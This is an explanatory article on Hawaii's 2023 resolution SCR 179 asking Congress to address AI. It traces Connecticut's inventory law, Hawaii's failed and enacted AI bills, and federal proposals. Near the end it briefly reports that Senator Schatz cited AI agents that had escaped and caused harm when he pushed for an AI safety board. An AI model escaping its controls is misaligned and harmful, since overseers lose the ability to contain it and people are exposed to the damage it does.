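Haigh's sentence for AP also made the resolution sound firmer than it is. Haigh wrote that it "urges Congress to adopt safety guidelines" and to limit AI in the use of force by the police and the military. In the Hawaii State Senate's final text, guidelines only "should be considered", and the police and the military are mentioned in a separate request for an evaluation. Fukumoto made a similar mistake by writing that the resolution suggests Congress adopt the guidelines.

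Stateline added one useful fact that the vote records could not establish, that the resolution had bipartisan support.

### What Lee said about regulating AI

Lee told AP that Hawaii had passed no legislation governing AI in 2023 "simply because I think at the time, we didn't know what to do". Two months later he told Stateline that nobody had a "silver-bullet solution" for what to do next. He called the definition of AI "so gray" because the field is broad, still expanding and poorly understood. He also thought few people in state governments or other traditional institutions had experience with AI.

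The definitions of AI that Stateline collected can leave it unclear whether a law covers a particular program. Suppose a state agency ranks applicants for public housing with a fixed formula. The program does not learn from experience, so Connecticut's definition would cover it only if it worked in "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". A Rhode Island measure would cover it if ranking applicants "resembles human cognitive abilities". Lawyers could argue over either condition. SCR 179 does not define AI, and it does not need to because nobody has to comply with it.

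Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, told Stateline that legislators could often manage without a precise definition of AI by setting criteria that every automated system must meet, whatever algorithm it uses. This approach works well for a ban on discrimination, since a rejected applicant suffers the same harm from a simple formula as from a neural network. It works less well for a law requiring agencies to list their AI systems, because officials need to know what belongs on the list.

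Jennifer Stewart, a Democratic state representative in Rhode Island, did not think uncertainty was a reason to wait. She told Stateline that lawmakers should not be "nervous or scared about wading into these waters". By late July 2023, according to Haigh, 14 states and Puerto Rico had adopted resolutions or enacted legislation on AI. That figure includes nonbinding resolutions like Hawaii's, so it overstates how many states had regulated AI.

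### The Connecticut law Lee wanted to follow

Lee told AP that he hoped to introduce a bill in 2024 similar to Connecticut's new law, which covers the state's own use of AI. Its main requirements were these:

- The Department of Administrative Services had to make an inventory of the state's AI systems, with impact assessments, by the end of 2023. It then had to keep assessing them.
- The Judicial Department had to make a similar inventory and write policies to prevent discrimination.
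- The Office of Policy and Management had to produce rules by 1 February 2024 for how agencies develop, buy, use and assess AI.
- A working group of 21 members had to recommend further measures by the same date, possibly including requirements for private companies.

The first three are in Route Fifty's *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023), and the last is in Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*. The inventories are annual, according to Chen (2024), an analyst for the Connecticut legislature. Haigh reported that the state would publish its inventory online.

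Connecticut had a specific reason to start there. A clinic at Yale Law School had found that government bodies in the state were already using AI to assign students to magnet schools, set bail and distribute welfare benefits, mostly with algorithms the public knew little about. With an inventory, legislators at least know which systems exist, so it is a sensible first step for a legislature that does not know what to do. Connecticut took that step in the same spring that Hawaii adopted SCR 179. Lee's explanation is therefore incomplete, because Hawaii could have required an inventory without deciding how to regulate AI, although it would still have needed staff able to judge whether a system discriminates.

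A Hawaii version would have addressed the risk of bias raised in the resolution, at least inside state government. It would have done little about job losses or attacks on infrastructure. It also might not have covered much of the police technology that the resolution urged national leaders to evaluate, because the counties run Hawaii's main police forces.

Lee also wanted a permanent working group or department for AI, staffed with the right experts, but admitted that they were hard to find. Texas, North Dakota and West Virginia had already created bodies to study their agencies' use of AI.

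### Should a state address Congress?

Lee does not seem to have explained publicly why a state should take this subject to Congress. His remarks suggest that he did so because he thought AI needed attention and his own legislature was not ready to write a law, but this is only an inference. He also planned a state bill, so he evidently did not think that asking Congress was enough.

There is a decent case for Lee's approach. A state cannot regulate some uses of AI, most obviously military ones. Companies also offer the same chatbots across the country, so one federal rule could replace fifty state ones. Fukumoto noted that a resolution is the most state lawmakers can do to influence governments and organizations outside Hawaii. It also did not require the Legislature to spend money or settle on a policy. And there was some point in prodding Congress in March 2023, when LexisNexis described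 it as "largely inactive" on AI.

The little effort it takes to pass a resolution is also a weakness. Congress had no duty to reply, and members who received the text had little way of knowing how much Hawaii's legislators cared about it. The request was also easy to overlook among the state's many others. Fukumoto counted over 60 measures that session directed at bodies outside the state, on subjects as varied as military training ranges, Taiwan and the wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant.

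The other objection is that a resolution can substitute for action. Fukumoto observed that resolutions about Hawaii's own government often begin as ideas without enough support to pass as bills, and that legislators could pass a law if the matter were a priority. This objection doesn't apply to military AI, but it has some merit for the AI that state agencies use. Still, nobody has identified a bill that SCR 179 displaced. If Lee was right that legislators did not know what to enact, they probably would have done nothing about AI in 2023 without the resolution.

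James Maroney, the Democratic state senator behind Connecticut's law, told Haigh that the federal government should ideally lead on AI, but that it cannot act as fast as a state legislature. He said data privacy policy had "to bubble up from the states". If AI policy develops the same way, a state can help Congress more by passing a law that others can copy than by asking for a discussion. Members of Congress could find out what Connecticut's inventory cost and which systems it missed, but Hawaii's resolution would give them no such evidence.

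Maroney's next bill shows that states can also be slow. It would have regulated private companies, which Connecticut found much harder than regulating itself. The state Senate passed the bill 24 to 12, on party lines, in April 2024 (Connecticut Public, 2024). Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, thought it was premature and better left to a federal or multi-state effort. The bill died in the state House without a vote after Lamont threatened a veto, according to *CT Democrats to make new push for AI reform* (Cross, 2024).

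Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky, was more skeptical of the rush to legislate. He told Stateline that fear was driving an "avalanche of bills", and that a news story could prompt legislators to act even if it did not affect their constituents. SCR 179 partly fits this description, since Lee introduced it about three months after ChatGPT became famous and its recitals do not mention any problem in Hawaii. But Westerfield was worried about legislators who see everything as a reason to legislate, and SCR 179 requests a discussion, which is about the mildest reaction available. His warning applies better to a bill that Hawaii considered the following year.

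### Hawaii's own attempts to regulate AI

Lee did not sponsor that bill, SB 2572. LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024) lists one Democratic sponsor, and a letter from the technology industry group TechNet, filed with the testimony on the bill, identifies the sponsor as Gabbard (Mike Gabbard, another state senator). No Connecticut-style bill from Lee has been found. Lee was also no longer vice-chair of the Senate's technology committee by February 2024, when witnesses addressed Sharon Moriwaki by that title.

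SB 2572, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), went much further than anything Lee had described. Under the bill, nobody could deploy an AI product in the state without first giving a new state office "affirmative proof" of its safety. The bill cited the 2023 open letters and their warnings of existential risk, a subject SCR 179 had left out. It also adopted the precautionary principle, under which the government should act against a substantial possible risk even if the evidence is speculative.

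State officials objected to the bill. Hawaii's chief information officer, Douglas Murdock, wrote in *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock* (2024) that its definition of AI was too broad and that there were not enough qualified experts to staff the office. He suggested making companies submit their internal controls for review and holding them strictly liable for harm. The Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, which would have housed the office, said it lacked the expertise and proposed moving the work to Murdock's agency. This supports what Lee had told AP about the shortage of people with experience. TechNet pointed out that the bill's definition of AI could include spam filters.

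Travis Mandel, a computer scientist at the University of Hawaii at Hilo, said in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Legislature tackles artificial intelligence* (2024) that SB 2572 seemed to prohibit students' AI projects unless each one received written approval. The Senate committees deferred the bill on 15 February 2024, and it went no further.

Representative Amy Perruso's companion bill in the House, HB 2176, began with similar language. After agencies and businesses objected, a House committee reduced it to a working group that would write guidelines for AI, which was close to Lee's idea. The group would have included both Murdock and the president of the University of Hawaii, along with members chosen by legislative leaders, with invitations to the health care and travel industries. Another 2024 House proposal, which more closely resembled the Connecticut law, would have required an initial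 risk assessment when the state adopted AI for government purposes.

None of these became law. Blair, Civil Beat's politics editor, counted no AI bills enacted in 2023 and two in 2024, one for a wildfire forecasting project at the university and the other against deceptive deepfakes in elections. In 2025 Hawaii introduced more bills on AI innovation and development than any other state, according to a Council of State Governments report that Blair summarized. Every Hawaii bill the council tracked failed that session, including one for a statewide AI governance center and one that would have required companies to tell consumers when they were talking to a chatbot.

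Senator Karl Rhoads, who wrote the 2024 deepfakes law, told Blair that AI was so complicated "that it's hard to know whether you're even asking the right questions". Lee had said something very similar more than two years earlier. Representative Andrew Garrett, who had voted for SCR 179 in the House Finance Committee, thought the failures reflected a lack of coordination and said that Hawaii had no cohesive strategy on AI.

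President Donald Trump had issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 imposing a national AI standard, which threatened to limit the states' own laws. Garrett told Blair that Hawaii "shouldn't wait on Washington to decide how AI is used here". Some members of the Legislature, which in 2023 had asked Washington to pay attention to AI, now wanted to make sure that federal policy did not stop them from acting.

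The order helped revive the chatbot bill, according to Civil Beat's *State lawmakers want to protect Hawaiʻi kids from AI chatbots* (2026). A parent's complaint also helped. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Legislators consider adding protections for children interacting with AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a constituent showed Senator Jarrett Keohokalole sexually suggestive and violent messages that a Character.AI chatbot had sent to a 12-year-old girl. Westerfield had complained that legislators were reacting to stories from elsewhere, but this one came from a family in Hawaii.

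Governor Josh Green signed two AI bills on 14 July 2026, and both took effect immediately, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Green approves bills that cracks down on artificial intelligence* (2026). Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* (2026) describes both laws. One lets victims of malicious deepfakes sue for up to $25,000 per piece of content, plus punitive damages. The other requires chatbot operators to make certain disclosures, prepare responses for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and report to the state health department every year. It also restricts addictive design aimed at minors.

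There is no evidence that SCR 179 led to either law. The resolution does not mention deepfakes or chatbots, although the only witness who wrote in support of its companion in 2023 raised both.

Hawaii is still working out how its own agencies should use AI. In November 2026, the Senate Committee on Labor and Technology, which approved Lee's resolution in 2023, joined a House committee for a briefing on AI in government operations, privacy, cybersecurity and workforce development (Maui Now, *Legislative briefing focuses on responsible AI policy, cybersecurity*, 2026).

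### What followed in Washington

Neither Congress nor Hawaii's delegation is known to have replied to the resolution. LegiScan's history of the measure lists no reply, though a private one might not appear there.

Congress discussed AI that year, as Hawaii's resolution had asked, but the discussion had started before Lee filed it. Ted Lieu had introduced the ChatGPT-written resolution in January. In May a lawyer from Idaho testified to Congress about the secret algorithms that the state had used to assess people with developmental disabilities for care. In June the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, spoke of legislation to maximize AI's benefits and reduce its risks, but didn't commit to details. Public alarm about ChatGPT is enough to explain this activity in Congress.

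Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was in the delegation that was due to receive the copies and has since become one of the stronger advocates of federal AI rules. After Trump's order, he said that Congress had a responsibility to act quickly but that states "must be allowed to act in the public interest in the meantime". In mid-2026 he introduced a bipartisan bill to require clear labels on AI-generated material and chatbots, according to Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* (2026).

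By October, Schatz was asking for much more. Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, reported that Schatz and fellow Democratic senators Mark Warner and Andy Kim had tried to force a vote on a bill to create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. The bill would require developers to share new models with the federal government before releasing them to the public. Schatz argued that regulation was needed to reduce the risk of catastrophe and cited AI agents that had already escaped and caused harm. Those incidents are a far more likely cause of the proposal than Hawaii's resolution three years earlier.

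The Schatz bill is closer to SB 2572 than to Lee's resolution, because both bills would involve the government before a model reaches the public. Requiring developers to share a model asks less of them than requiring them to prove it safe. The federal government is also better placed than a state to require sharing, because it can hire from the whole country and one review could serve every state.
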